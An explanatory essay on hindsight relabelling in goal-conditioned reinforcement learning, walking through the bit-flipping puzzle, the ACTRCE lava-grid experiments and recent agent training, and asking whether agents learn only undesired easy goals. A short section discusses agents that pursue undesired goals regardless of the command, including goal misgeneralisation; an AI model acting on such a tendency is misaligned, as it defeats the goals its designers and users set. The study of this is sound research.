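# Does learning easy goals help an agent learn hard ones, or does it master only the undesirable tasks?

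## How an agent that takes goals in words learns from failed attempts

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which one agent learns to pursue many goals and receives the current goal as an input. The goal may be a position for a robot's hand, an image, or a sentence such as "go to the green torch". The agent learns by trial and error, and early in training it fails at almost every goal people give it. A common remedy, dating from 2017, is to treat a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at whatever goal the agent happened to reach. Early on, the agent mostly reaches easy goals, which may not be the ones its designers want it to reach.

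### States, actions, rewards and goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step it observes a state s and picks an action a, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that follow instructions, gives the standard definition of the task, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards more. The agent doesn't know at first how the environment reacts or where the rewards are, so it has to find out by acting.

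Many methods also estimate a value function. V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in s. With an accurate Q for the best policy, choosing is simple: take the action with the largest Q. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate Q by moving each estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward that followed the action, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. Repeated updates carry value backwards from a rewarded state to the states that lead to it.

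A goal-conditioned agent takes the goal g as an additional input. Its policy is π(a|s, g), its value function is Q(s, a, g), and one network serves every goal. Each goal has a test that returns 1 if a state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise, and the result is the reward. An agent told to reach the green torch earns 1 when it arrives and 0 at every step before that. Researchers call such a reward sparse.

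Sparse rewards are easy to write and define success exactly. A designer could instead reward the agent for progress, such as each centimetre it moves a box closer to its target. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tried several such rewards on a simulated robot arm and solved none of their tasks. Some arms learned not to touch the box, probably because a clumsy push in the wrong direction reduced their reward.

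### Why a rare reward stalls learning

Andrychowicz and colleagues use a small puzzle to illustrate the problem with sparse rewards. The state is a row of n bits, each 0 or 1, and action i flips bit i. Each episode, or attempt, begins with a random row and a random target row and lasts n steps. In their version, the agent receives −1 on every step until the row matches the target. A reward of 0 before the match and 1 at the match creates the same difficulty and is easier to follow.

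With 13 bits there are 8,192 possible rows, and 13 flips pass through at most 14 of them, so an agent that flips at random hits its target at best once in about 585 episodes, which still allows many hits in a training run. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion rows, and the best case is one hit in 27 billion episodes. An agent that never hits the target has only rewards of zero in its memory. Deep Q-learning then moves every estimate towards 0 + γ · 0, so no action looks better than any other and the agent keeps flipping at random.

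Andrychowicz and colleagues found that ordinary deep Q-learning solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits. They argue that bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states, a common remedy, would not help here. The agent already visits many different rows, but there are too many to search.

### One failed episode, stored twice

Take three bits, a start of 000 and a target of 111. The agent flips bit 1, then bit 3, then bit 1 again, and ends at 001. It has failed. It has also shown, without meaning to, one way of getting from 000 to 001. Hindsight relabelling stores the episode a second time as if 001 had been the target all along:

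| Step | Stored with the original goal, 111 | Stored again with the goal reached, 001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000, flip bit 1, reward 0, now 100 | 000, flip bit 1, reward 0, now 100 |
| 2 | 100, flip bit 3, reward 0, now 101 | 100, flip bit 3, reward 0, now 101 |
| 3 | 101, flip bit 1, reward 0, now 001 | 101, flip bit 1, **reward 1**, now 001 |

The agent can learn nothing from the middle column. In the right-hand column, the last step has a reward, and the update rule carries it back to the earlier steps. With γ = 0.98 and the episode ending at the goal, the values for the goal 001 go to 1 for flipping bit 1 at 101, 0.98 for flipping bit 3 at 100, and about 0.96 for flipping bit 1 at 000.

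The route is longer than necessary, since flipping bit 3 alone would have reached the goal. But deep Q-learning chooses actions by their values rather than copying routes. Once another episode flips bit 3 at 000 and lands on 001, that action gets a value of 1 for the goal 001. This exceeds 0.96, so the agent chooses it.

None of this rewards the agent for reaching 111, so any help with that goal has to come through the network, which all goals share. The best policy for every target is to flip a bit that differs from the target, and each relabelled episode provides a little evidence for that rule. With relabelling, deep Q-learning solved the puzzle for up to 50 bits. A 50-bit puzzle has more than 10¹⁵ possible targets, so the agent can have practised only a tiny share of them.

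### The algorithm, and what it needs

The full procedure repeats six steps.

1. Draw a goal g and a starting state.
2. Run the current policy towards g for one episode, with some random actions or noise mixed in.
3. Store every transition (state, action, reward, next state) together with g in a large memory, the replay buffer.
4. Pick one or more goals that the episode did achieve. The simplest choice is the final state.
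5. Store every transition again under each of these goals, with the reward worked out afresh.
6. Draw random batches from the buffer and update the network on them.

Steps 4 and 5 are the new part; deep Q-learning already used a replay buffer. They work only if someone can name, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. They also require that the goal affect what the agent does but not how the environment responds. Flipping bit 3 at 100 gives 101 whatever the agent was trying to reach, so the record stays true under any goal.

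Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the simulated arm three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The arm learned all three almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. Relabelling worked best when they paired each transition with four or eight substitute goals, taken from states later in the same episode. Performance fell with more than eight, because attempts stored under their original goals became too small a share of the buffer. Relabelled successes evidently supplement those attempts but cannot replace them.

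The learning method in step 6 must also be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that a different policy chose. On-policy methods make an action more likely when it led to more reward than expected, and they assume that the current policy, with the current goal, chose the action. A relabelled transition violates this assumption. The agent in the example flipped bit 1 at 000 while aiming for 111, and a policy aiming for 001 might almost never do so. Deep Q-learning can still learn from this transition, because its update uses only what followed the action and the highest estimated value among the possible next actions.

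Andrychowicz and colleagues write that their method "may be seen as a form of implicit curriculum", a curriculum being an order of training goals in which easier ones come first. The order arises without anyone planning it, because every substitute goal is one the agent has just reached. An untrained arm mostly leaves the box where it is or knocks it a little way, so the first substitute goals lie close to the box's starting point. As the arm gets better at pushing, boxes end up farther away, and so do the substitute goals.

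The remark fits the robot arm better than the 50-bit puzzle. In the puzzle, 50 random flips end on average about 22 bits away from the start, while a random target lies 25 bits away, so even at the start of training the substitute goals are only slightly nearer than the real ones. The easy cases come from the last steps of each episode, when the agent is only a flip or two from the episode's final row of bits. In both settings the drift depends on the agent's ability. The designers' wishes affect it only through the original goals, which influence where the agent goes.

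### Goals as sentences

For the robot arm, the program can easily name the goal that a state satisfies, because the goal is the position of the box, three numbers it can read off the state. Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) point out in *ACTRCE* that this works poorly for an agent that sees through a camera. If the task is to walk up to an object, each direction of approach produces a different final image, and no part of any one image represents having arrived, but one short sentence can describe the goal that all these images satisfy.

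In *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* (Colas, Akakzia and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm faces three coloured blocks, and nine yes-or-no relations record which blocks are close to or above which others. Thirty-five arrangements are physically possible. From a given start, a sentence such as "get red above green" fits 16.7 final arrangements on average. A vague sentence can fit a large share of the possible outcomes, so an agent can satisfy some sentences by accident more easily than others.

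A network cannot process a sentence as text, so an encoder first turns it into a list of numbers. Chan and colleagues compared two encoders. The first is a recurrent network that processes the words one at a time, updating a vector of 256 numbers after each. The vector after the last word represents the goal. This encoder is trained along with the rest of the agent. The second was already trained on a large body of text to determine whether one sentence follows from another. It gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, which may help the agent handle words that were absent from its own training. In both designs, a second network processes the camera image, the goal vector strengthens some image features and weakens others, and a final network computes a value for each action.

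When goals are given in words, relabelling requires a description of what the agent achieved. Chan and colleagues call the function that provides it the teacher. If the agent is told to go to the armour but ends up at the blue torch, the teacher supplies "Go to blue torch", and the episode goes into the buffer with that instruction and a reward of 1. A person could be the teacher, but Chan and colleagues used a program with access to the game's internal state. In the block world, a simulated "social partner" describes one of the changes the arm made.

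Several descriptions of a result may be true at once. The blue torch, for example, may also be the largest blue object in the room, so someone has to decide which description the agent hears. The ACTRCE algorithm takes the goal at the start of an episode from the subset that the designers want, but the teacher may describe the result with any true sentence in the language.

### How present agents are trained

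In 2026, most agents that take goals in words are large language models that act through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. A smaller number are robots. Both kinds start from a network already trained on enormous amounts of text, or text and images.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents one such training run in unusual detail. The team's largest model first learned to predict the next word-piece, or token, in 15.1 trillion tokens of text. It then trained on about 1.9 trillion additional, carefully chosen tokens, including records of agents at work. During reinforcement learning, which came next, separate copies of the model practised search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and an automatic verifier scored each attempt. The team then merged the copies and finished with supervised training on demonstrations.

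The reinforcement learning stage used a variant of group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each task the model makes a group of attempts, 32 in the case of search. The score of each attempt, minus the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation, determines how much more or less likely its actions become. When every attempt in a group earns the same score, the K2 Team discard the group because there is nothing to compare. The model therefore learns nothing from a task it always fails, just as in the bit-flipping puzzle. It avoids this problem mainly because its earlier training lets it succeed occasionally from the start, and partly because some of the verifiers give partial credit. The method is also close to on-policy, because the team drop any attempt containing tokens from a version of the model more than five updates old. It can therefore make little use of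 episodes that belong to a different goal.

Other large models of 2026 went through a similar stage. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes training a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for coding, tool use and search that come from running the code or checking the state of the environment afterwards.

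Relabelling is still used in more specialised work. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, estimates that standard pipelines for training language-model agents discard 60 to 75 per cent of the episodes they collect. In Ding's example, an agent compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit, so it fails the task even though its comparison is sound. To reuse such episodes, one language model writes a new request that the episode does satisfy, and a second checks it. The agent then trains on the request and episode by imitation, so it does not need an off-policy method. On web tasks kept out of training, this raised the success rate by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points over training on successes alone. Training on the same failures without new requests did far worse, which suggests that the gain came from the relabelling, not from the extra data.

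*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) is closest to the original idea. If the prompt asks for 24 and the model gets 20 in its working, the method changes the prompt to ask for 20 and reuses the attempt in reinforcement learning as a success. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) uses relabelled episodes to write lessons into a knowledge base for the agent.

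A related technique starts without a task. In *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a model explores a set of tools, and a second step writes a task to fit what the exploration achieved. The model then attempts that task from scratch, and the 13,824 accepted attempts serve as training data. *SynWeaver* (2026) similarly derives tasks for web agents from observed changes on websites.

Most robots that follow instructions now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a sentence as input and output movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works by Kadam and Parsa (2026), the final step is usually supervised training on demonstrations with the target robot. Some newer systems also learn from their own failures, by giving the policy a rating of each action or episode without changing the instruction.

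Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, do change the instruction. A vision-language model labels a video of the failed attempt with what the robot did, or with "nothing of interest." The label becomes the new instruction, and the model scores every attempt in the group against it. This again creates a mismatch between goal and action, because GRPO assumes the actions were chosen for the new instruction, when the robot chose them for the original one. The exact correction multiplies one probability ratio per step, and over a long episode the product becomes tiny, with a median of about two in a trillion. Xu and colleagues instead correct each step separately, which introduces a small bias.

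In a test of a single task on a real robot arm, "put the green container in the bowl", relabelling raised success from 0 to 56 per cent within 160 attempts, compared with 22 per cent for plain GRPO. In simulation, the substitute instructions for the command "close the microwave" included the opposite, "Pull the microwave door open". With relabelling, success on this task reached 60 per cent by the sixtieth update and 94 per cent in the end, while plain GRPO stayed at zero. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the substitute instructions among the groups of attempts, so that the words no longer matched the behaviour, success fell from 94 per cent to zero.

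## The worry as an argument: easy and hard goals, desirable and undesirable goals

A robot arm that must close a microwave door can evidently benefit from practice at opening it. In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Chan and colleagues consider how this way of learning could go wrong. They ask whether an agent "only learns to accomplish easier tasks which are undesirable" when the desirable tasks are very difficult.

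The example is a 9 by 9 grid of tiles in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. The grid has one goal tile and at least one lava tile in each of three colours, red, blue and green. An episode ends when the agent steps on a goal tile or a lava tile, or after 25 moves. The designers want an agent that obeys "Reach red goal" and the corresponding commands for blue and green. An untrained agent wanders, and some of its walks end in lava. Hindsight relabelling stores a walk that ends on red lava in the replay buffer as a success at "Reach red lava".

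### Three measures of difficulty

The most direct measure of a goal's difficulty is the current policy's success rate, p. A goal is easy if the policy's attempts at it often succeed, and hard if they almost never do. For language models, researchers usually estimate p from repeated attempts and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

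Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, a study of language models learning mathematics, call a problem hard if pass@k is close to zero for a large k. They sampled up to 128 attempts per problem and let each run to 32,000 tokens, because cutting long answers short can make an easy problem look hard. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, treat a problem as out of reach if the model fails all 128 attempts, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. They treat a problem as feasible if the success rate is at least 12.5 per cent, which is one success in eight attempts on average. The model occasionally solves problems that fall between these thresholds.

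Qu and colleagues measure difficulty against the model as it was before training, so their labels never change. If difficulty is measured against the current policy instead, a hard goal becomes easy once the agent has learned it. "Learning a hard goal" therefore has to mean learning a goal that was hard when practice began.

Another measure is the distance from a starting state to a goal under the best possible policy, which Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) define in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In an environment without randomness, this distance is proportional to the number of steps. It can differ by direction, since jumping off a ledge can take fewer steps than climbing back up. It doesn't depend on the agent's own ability, so a tile twelve steps away stays at that distance as the agent improves.

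One can also count the steps that an agent has to combine. If a task has M independent steps that must all succeed, its success rate is the product of the steps' success rates. Wang and colleagues give the example of five steps that each succeed 30 per cent of the time. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, well inside their out-of-reach range. If training raises each step to 70 per cent, the task's success rate rises to 0.7⁵, or about 0.168, and the task becomes feasible. The border is less sharp than the labels suggest, though, because even at a success rate of 0.0024, a run of 128 attempts contains at least one success about 27 per cent of the time.

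These measures can rank the same goals differently. In the three-dimensional game that Chan and colleagues used alongside the grid, trained agents carried out 97 per cent of commands to visit two objects, but only 80 per cent of commands to visit one. If difficulty depended only on the number of parts, the one-object commands would have been easier. They were harder because of the rooms. Seven objects lay scattered around a larger room, some out of view, while for the two-object commands five objects stood in a row in front of the agent.

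The grid is a second case. When Chan and colleagues increased the lava tiles from three to six, success at reaching the goal tiles fell from 83 to 63 per cent for agents whose teacher described only desired outcomes. Each command still named a single tile, and the grid stayed the same size.

The worry depends on difficulty as measured by success rate, because success rate determines which outcomes fill the replay buffer. Distance and number of parts help explain low success rates. Human ratings of difficulty, which often disagree with model-based ratings, matter mainly when people supply the supervision.

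### Desirability is the designers' choice

Chan and colleagues write 𝒢 for the set of all goals that the language can describe, and 𝒢_d for the desired goals, the subset that they want the agent to achieve. All other goals are undesired. In the simple version of the grid, 𝒢 has eight members and 𝒢_d has three. The five undesired goals are reaching lava of each colour, "Avoid any goal" and, surprisingly, "Avoid any lava".

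Chan and colleagues leave "Avoid any lava" out of their desired goals, although most people would want a robot to stay out of lava. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that an agent can satisfy the goal by shuffling between two plain tiles until time runs out. Every walk that ends on the red goal tile also avoids lava, so the same walk achieves both a desired goal and an undesired one. The agent's movements can't show whether the walk is desired or undesired, because the designers assign those labels to the sentences that describe the goals. In a harder version of the grid, Chan and colleagues put "Reach red goal and Avoid any lava" among 21 desired goals, and "Avoid any lava and Avoid any goal" among the 17 undesired ones.

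Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) express this choice in a line of code in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*. Their simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, practises moving in as many different ways as it can. Without further guidance, it learns to walk in every direction. The researchers then declared the south off limits and asked a language model for a function that returns 1 if the robot's y-coordinate is above zero and a lower value otherwise. They set the lower value to 0 and multiplied the robot's reward by the function's output, and the robot learned to go north. Reversing the inequality would make the north undesired without changing the robot, the ground or the effort of walking.

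Designers often have good reasons for their choice. Yang and colleagues also discouraged a simulated cheetah from rolling over, which could damage a real robot. But "undesired" covers harmless outcomes too. When Ding's shopping agent finds a supplier slightly above the price limit, it misses its goal but harms no one. Ding calls success and failure "task-relative, not trajectory-absolute", meaning that the same trajectory can fail at one task and succeed at another. How serious the worry is depends partly on whether the easy undesired goals are harmful, like the lava, or harmless, like the supplier.

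### Four combinations

Difficulty depends on the agent and its environment, desirability on the designers' list, and either can change while the other stays fixed. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) supplies examples from simulated robots that practise varied movements without a task. They learn to stand but struggle to walk or run, and they may pick up tripping and rolling, or move into pitfalls. If the designers also forbid an area, as Yang and colleagues did, all four combinations occur for one robot early in training:

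| | Desired | Undesired |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Stand upright | Roll over |
| **Hard** | Run to a distant permitted spot | Run to an equally distant forbidden spot |

In practice, desirable goals may still tend to be the hard ones. Designers seldom train an agent to do what it already does, so the goals they choose tend to be hard at the start. Desired goals also tend to be specific, so there are many more ways to miss them than to achieve them.

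Whether undesirable goals are easier than desirable ones depends on the environment. Suppose that the goal and lava tiles lie at random places on the grid and that an untrained agent wanders without regard to them. It's then equally likely to hit any one of them first. With three goal tiles and three lava tiles, half of the walks that reach any of these tiles end in lava. That grid has one red lava tile and one red goal tile, so "Reach red lava" is as easy for this agent as "Reach red goal". With six lava tiles, two thirds of the walks end in lava, and lava of a given colour is on average about twice as easy to reach as the goal of that colour.

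### Skill and tendency

An agent that walks into lava on command has a skill, which is the ability to achieve a goal when told to. If the agent walks into lava when told to reach the goal tile, it has a tendency, which means that it pursues a goal without being told to.

Researchers who evaluate language models draw a similar line between capabilities and propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do, and propensities as what it "tends" to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical difference. In its model, more of a capability never lowers the chance of success, but too much or too little of a propensity can. In the paper's example, a system must choose the fuller of two pots, a red one with $100 and a blue one with $101. Even a slight preference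 for red makes it fail, although it can compare the two sums. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether a system lacks the skill or has an unhelpful tendency.

Telling the two apart in the grid takes at least two commands. The table compares four imaginary agents in the grid with three lava tiles, and counts only walks that end on a goal or lava tile.

| Agent | "Reach red lava": ends on red lava | "Reach red goal": ends on red goal tile | "Reach red goal": ends on red lava |
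|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders at random | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Has only the lava skill | Mostly | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Goes to red lava whatever the command | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
| Has both skills | Mostly | Mostly | Rarely |

The wanderer sometimes ends up in lava after the command "Reach red goal", but only by accident. A rate well above 1 in 6 in the last column would be evidence of a tendency to go there. An agent that obeys the lava command would look the same in the first column as one that ignores all commands and always goes to lava.

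Xu and colleagues observed a tendency of this sort in a real robot arm, which often grasped a roll of tape whatever the instruction before reinforcement learning. Their simulated microwave task shows that practising a substitute goal need not create such a tendency. The relabelled instructions included "Put the mug inside the microwave", but the fully trained policy no longer went for the mug at all when told to "close the microwave". The test used only that command, so it doesn't show whether the arm kept its skill with the mug.

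"Masters only undesirable tasks" can mean two things. On the skill reading, every goal the agent reliably achieves on command is undesired. On the tendency reading, the agent pursues undesired goals even when its command names a desired one. Chan and colleagues describe what the agent "learns to accomplish", which fits the skill reading. An agent with only the lava skill is useless to its designers and dangerous mainly if somebody gives it the lava command, whereas an agent with the tendency is dangerous under ordinary commands. The tendency reading depends on a further claim, such as that the network has learned to ignore the command, or that it pursues the wrong goal in new situations (goal misgeneralisation).

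### The argument in four premises

Chan and colleagues express the worry as a question. As an argument for the skill reading, it might go as follows:

1. While the desired goals are hard, attempts at them mostly end in undesired outcomes or in nothing.
2. The agent learns from what it achieves.
3. What it learns in this way does not help it achieve desired goals.
4. Nothing later redirects its learning towards desired goals.

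Therefore, the agent masters only undesired tasks.

The argument assumes that practice on undesired goals doesn't make the desired goals any easier. Attempts at the desired goals therefore keep ending in undesired states, which gives the agent more practice at reaching those states. The argument also assumes that enough practice leads to mastery, which is plausible for goals as simple as reaching a lava tile.

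We can test how attempts end just by counting outcomes during training. Premise 1 would be false if failed attempts at one desired goal often achieved another. This is fairly common for the wandering agent in the grid with three lava tiles. When the command is "Reach red goal", a third of the walks that reach a goal or lava tile end on the blue or green goal tile. The premise would also be false if earlier training had already made the desired goals easy. Large language models benefit from such training, but it doesn't make every desired goal easy. Qu and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics training set, and it failed all 32 on more than half of the problems.

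Failures also differ in whether they contain anything to learn from. Of Ding's 3,000 failed attempts at web tasks, 71.5 per cent passed the checks as correct demonstrations of some other request. In about 12 per cent of the failures, the agent repeated one action at least three times, and Ding's filter rejected most of these. After relabelling, Xu and colleagues could use nearly 80 per cent of the groups of attempts at the microwave task. In these two settings, failures therefore seem to produce undesired outcomes more often than nothing, although both figures depend on the judgement of the models that did the relabelling.

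The algorithm's designers decide whether the agent learns from what it achieves. In group relative policy optimisation without relabelling, premise 2 is false for a task that the agent always fails, because a group of identical scores produces no update. Relabelling makes the premise true. The designers can also use the teacher to limit which outcomes the agent learns from. Chan and colleagues tried an "optimistic" teacher, which describes an outcome only if it is a desired one, so a walk into lava never counts as a success. A suitable experiment compares such teachers on the same task.

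Most of the dispute is about transfer. Premise 3 is false if desired and undesired goals rely on the same abilities, and Chan and colleagues suspected that reaching lava and reaching a goal tile both require learning to steer. The natural test is to train one agent only on undesired goals, switch it to desired goals, and compare it with an agent that starts from scratch. In their version of this test, agents that had practiced reaching lava learned to reach goal tiles faster than those that started from scratch.

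Myers and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of policies, perfect performance between all nearby pairs of states implies perfect performance between distant ones. The proof requires that the nearby pairs cover the whole space, so it depends on where the agent has practised, whether or not the designers consider the practice goals desirable. If lava tiles are scattered over the same floor as the goal tiles, learning to reach the lava gives the agent practice nearly everywhere it needs to go. But if the goal tiles were behind a door the agent had never opened, the proof would not guarantee that it could reach them.

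The algorithm of Chan and colleagues is designed to make premise 4 partly false. Every episode begins with a goal from the desired set, so the agent keeps trying to reach goal tiles, and if it reaches one by luck, it gets a reward under the right command. The premise becomes true if the agent never has such a success, or if the designers stop too early. It could also be true of a curriculum that selects goals by success rate and never moves past the easy ones.

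Experiments on this point have to follow an agent over time. In the three-dimensional game, Chan and colleagues stopped all hindsight descriptions after the first 1 per cent of training, and the agents learned about as well as with descriptions throughout, so a short start was enough for ordinary rewards to take over. But the substitute goals in that game were the kind of commands the designers wanted anyway, which makes it a milder test than lava would be. Xu and colleagues built a form of redirection into their method by relabelling a group of attempts only when its average reward is below 0.8. Fewer groups are therefore relabelled as the robot gets better at the original command.

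### The alternative of learning nothing

Designers can escape the conclusion by turning relabelling off, which makes premise 2 false. Chan and colleagues compared the two approaches in the grids with three and six lava tiles, and without relabelling, an agent trained by ordinary deep Q-learning learned nothing in either. An agent that has mastered only lava achieves the desired goals no more often than one that has mastered nothing, and it has a skill that the designers didn't want.

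Even so, the agent without relabelling might do better in the end, because it can still succeed by luck and learn from that. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem alone, it often earned no reward until a chance success, then improved quickly. When they added an easy but unrelated problem, the model learned the hard one much more slowly. Relabelling makes an agent worse at desired goals only if practice on easy goals interferes in this way. If the practice merely fails to help, as premise 3 states, the agent does no worse at the desired goals.

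An agent that fails to learn is not necessarily harmless either. After 40 updates of plain group relative policy optimisation on "close the microwave", Xu and colleagues' robot arm was still approaching the same mug with similar grips, although it had never received a reward for doing anything with the mug.

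## An experiment that taught agents to reach lava before goals

Chan and colleagues tested the worry that agents master only the undesirable tasks in two appendices to their paper. In one experiment, they varied which outcomes the teacher described to the agent. In the other, they let agents learn only from undesired outcomes, such as walking into lava, before training them on the desired commands. Both experiments used the lava grid, with either three or six lava tiles.

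The agent sees the type and colour of every tile on the grid, so it doesn't have to search, but it must learn to steer and to work out which tile each command names. Every failure earns 0, so the agent scores the same for walking into lava as for wandering until its 25 moves run out.

### Four teachers

The ACTRCE algorithm follows the usual relabelling procedure, but it can use several teachers. After each episode, every teacher receives the final state and returns a sentence or nothing. For each sentence, the algorithm calculates the episode's reward with that sentence as the command, then stores the whole episode with that command.

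Chan and colleagues define four teachers. The table shows how each would respond to two failed attempts at "Reach red goal".

| Teacher | Walk ends on the blue goal tile | Walk ends on red lava |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: describes only desired outcomes | "Reach blue goal", reward 1 | Nothing |
| Knowledgeable: describes any outcome | "Reach blue goal", reward 1 | "Reach red lava", reward 1 |
| Discouraging: names a desired goal that the agent missed | "Reach red goal" or "Reach green goal", reward 0 | Any of the three desired commands, reward 0 |
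| Pessimistic: describes only undesired outcomes | Nothing, or "Avoid any lava", reward 1 | "Reach red lava", reward 1 |

It is unclear how the pessimistic teacher responds when the agent walks to the blue goal tile, because "Avoid any lava" is on the undesired list and is true of that walk. The paper doesn't say how a teacher chooses among several true sentences.

Chan and colleagues found that the agent needed failures to learn from, which the discouraging teacher provides. If every stored episode ended with a reward of 1, the network could fit the data by predicting high values everywhere, whatever the command.

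The main version of ACTRCE combines the knowledgeable and discouraging teachers. A reduced version, ACTRCE⁻, combines the optimistic and discouraging teachers, so it never stores a walk into lava as a success. The pessimistic teacher appears only in the second experiment, where it works alone.

### What happens when there is more lava

Suppose again that an untrained agent is equally likely to hit any goal or lava tile first. Going from three lava tiles to six then lowers its chance of hitting a desired goal first from a half to a third, and its chance of hitting the goal in the command first from a sixth to a ninth. The optimistic teacher can then describe a third of the contacts instead of half, while the knowledgeable teacher can describe every contact in both grids.

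Chan and colleagues trained each version for 32 million frames (steps in the grid) and measured success on the three desired commands. They ran each version only twice, with a different random seed each time.

| Version | Contacts stored as a success at first, with 3 and 6 lavas | Success with 3 lavas | Success with 6 lavas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning without a teacher | 1/6 and 1/9 | Learned nothing | Learned nothing |
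| Optimistic and discouraging | 1/2 and 1/3 | 83% | 63% |
| Knowledgeable and discouraging | All | About 80% | 80% |

Describing the walks into lava sped up learning in the grid with three lavas but made little difference to the final result. In the grid with six, it raised the final result by 17 percentage points. More lava makes the grid harder to cross even for a skilled agent, but this can't explain the whole drop under the optimistic teacher, because agents with the knowledgeable teacher did much better in the same grid.

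Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller amount of advice. It is less clear that advice becomes scarcer when we count it per step instead of per contact, because an episode that ends in lava is short and the next one begins at once. If each step had a 1 in 81 chance of landing on any particular goal or lava tile, an untrained agent would touch goal tiles equally often per thousand steps in both grids. But long walks would be rarer with more lava. About 21 per cent of walks would last 20 steps without a contact in the grid with three lavas, compared with 9 per cent in the grid with six. The optimistic teacher would then mostly describe walks to nearby goal tiles, which may partly explain why its agents did worse.

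It's surprising that plain deep Q-learning learned nothing, because one in every six or nine contacts was a success, compared with odds of one in billions in the bit-flipping puzzle. One possible reason is that the agents stopped exploring early. The share of random moves fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over the first 10,000 frames, or only a few hundred full-length episodes. After that, a poorly trained agent mostly follows its own estimates and may spend its 25 moves pushing against a wall. If so, a longer period of random moves might have narrowed the gap between plain deep Q-learning and the versions with teachers.

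The knowledgeable teacher adds examples of undesired outcomes, which also increases the total number of examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Agents with the optimistic teacher might have caught up if they had received as many successes from another source.

### Lava first, goals second

The second experiment tests transfer directly. Chan and colleagues trained agents for 5 million frames with the pessimistic teacher alone, then switched them to the optimistic and discouraging teachers. After the switch, they received the same kind of advice as agents trained with ACTRCE⁻ from scratch.

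The pretrained agents learned the desired commands much faster than the agents that started from scratch. They learned fastest of all with three lavas, and with six they learned about as fast as agents that had the knowledgeable teacher throughout and much faster than ACTRCE⁻. So premise 3 of the argument, that practice on undesired goals doesn't help with desired ones, is false in this grid. Chan and colleagues conclude that easier goals can "sometimes" help with harder ones, especially if both need similar abilities.

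The benefit must have come mainly through the network's weights, because the replay buffer held only 5,000 or 10,000 transitions. Even if the lava walks were still in it at the switch, new episodes would soon have replaced them.

The two stages had a great deal in common, which affects how far the result extends. No command appears in both the desired and undesired sets, but every word in the desired commands also occurs in the undesired ones. "Reach", "red", "blue" and "green" all appear in the lava commands, and "goal" appears in "Avoid any goal". An agent that can find red lava on command has already connected "red" with red tiles and learned which moves bring it closer to a tile. To reach the red goal, it only has to connect "goal" with a different type of tile. It would have more left to learn if the desired goals required new words or new movements.

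The desired goals were also not very hard. Even in the grid with six lavas, they were on average only about twice as hard for a wandering agent to reach as lava of the same colour. The experiment mostly shows transfer from undesired goals to desired goals of similar difficulty, although the appendix is titled "Can learning easy goals help learning difficult goals?" A closer test of the original worry would put the goal tiles where a wandering agent almost never goes, for example behind a long wall of lava with one gap.

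The pretrained agents had 5 million more frames of experience than the other agents, about 16 per cent of the length of the first experiment. A fairer comparison would give the other agents the same number of extra frames of ordinary training. I would not expect this to close the gap with six lavas, where ACTRCE⁻ was still at 63 per cent after 32 million frames, but it might account for some of the pretrained agents' lead with three lavas.

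The experiment had no control group pretrained on something unrelated. Any practice in the grid may teach the first layers of the network to tell tiles apart, and any practice at reaching tiles may teach steering. In one useful control, agents would pretrain on the same walks but with the lava sentences assigned at random. If these agents learned the desired commands just as quickly, the benefit would have little to do with the meaning of the commands. In another, agents would pretrain on reaching plain tiles by position, which requires steering but no colour words.

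Chan and colleagues report success only on desired commands, so it's unclear how well the pretrained agents had learned to reach lava. The pessimistic teacher provided no failures, so every stored attempt at "Reach red lava" ended on red lava. The agents may have learned something cruder, such as walking to the nearest coloured tile. They also didn't measure how often the agents still walked into lava after the second stage. A success rate of 80 per cent means one command in five failed, and those failures could be walks into lava, visits to the wrong goal tile or episodes that ran out of time.

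### Partial replications

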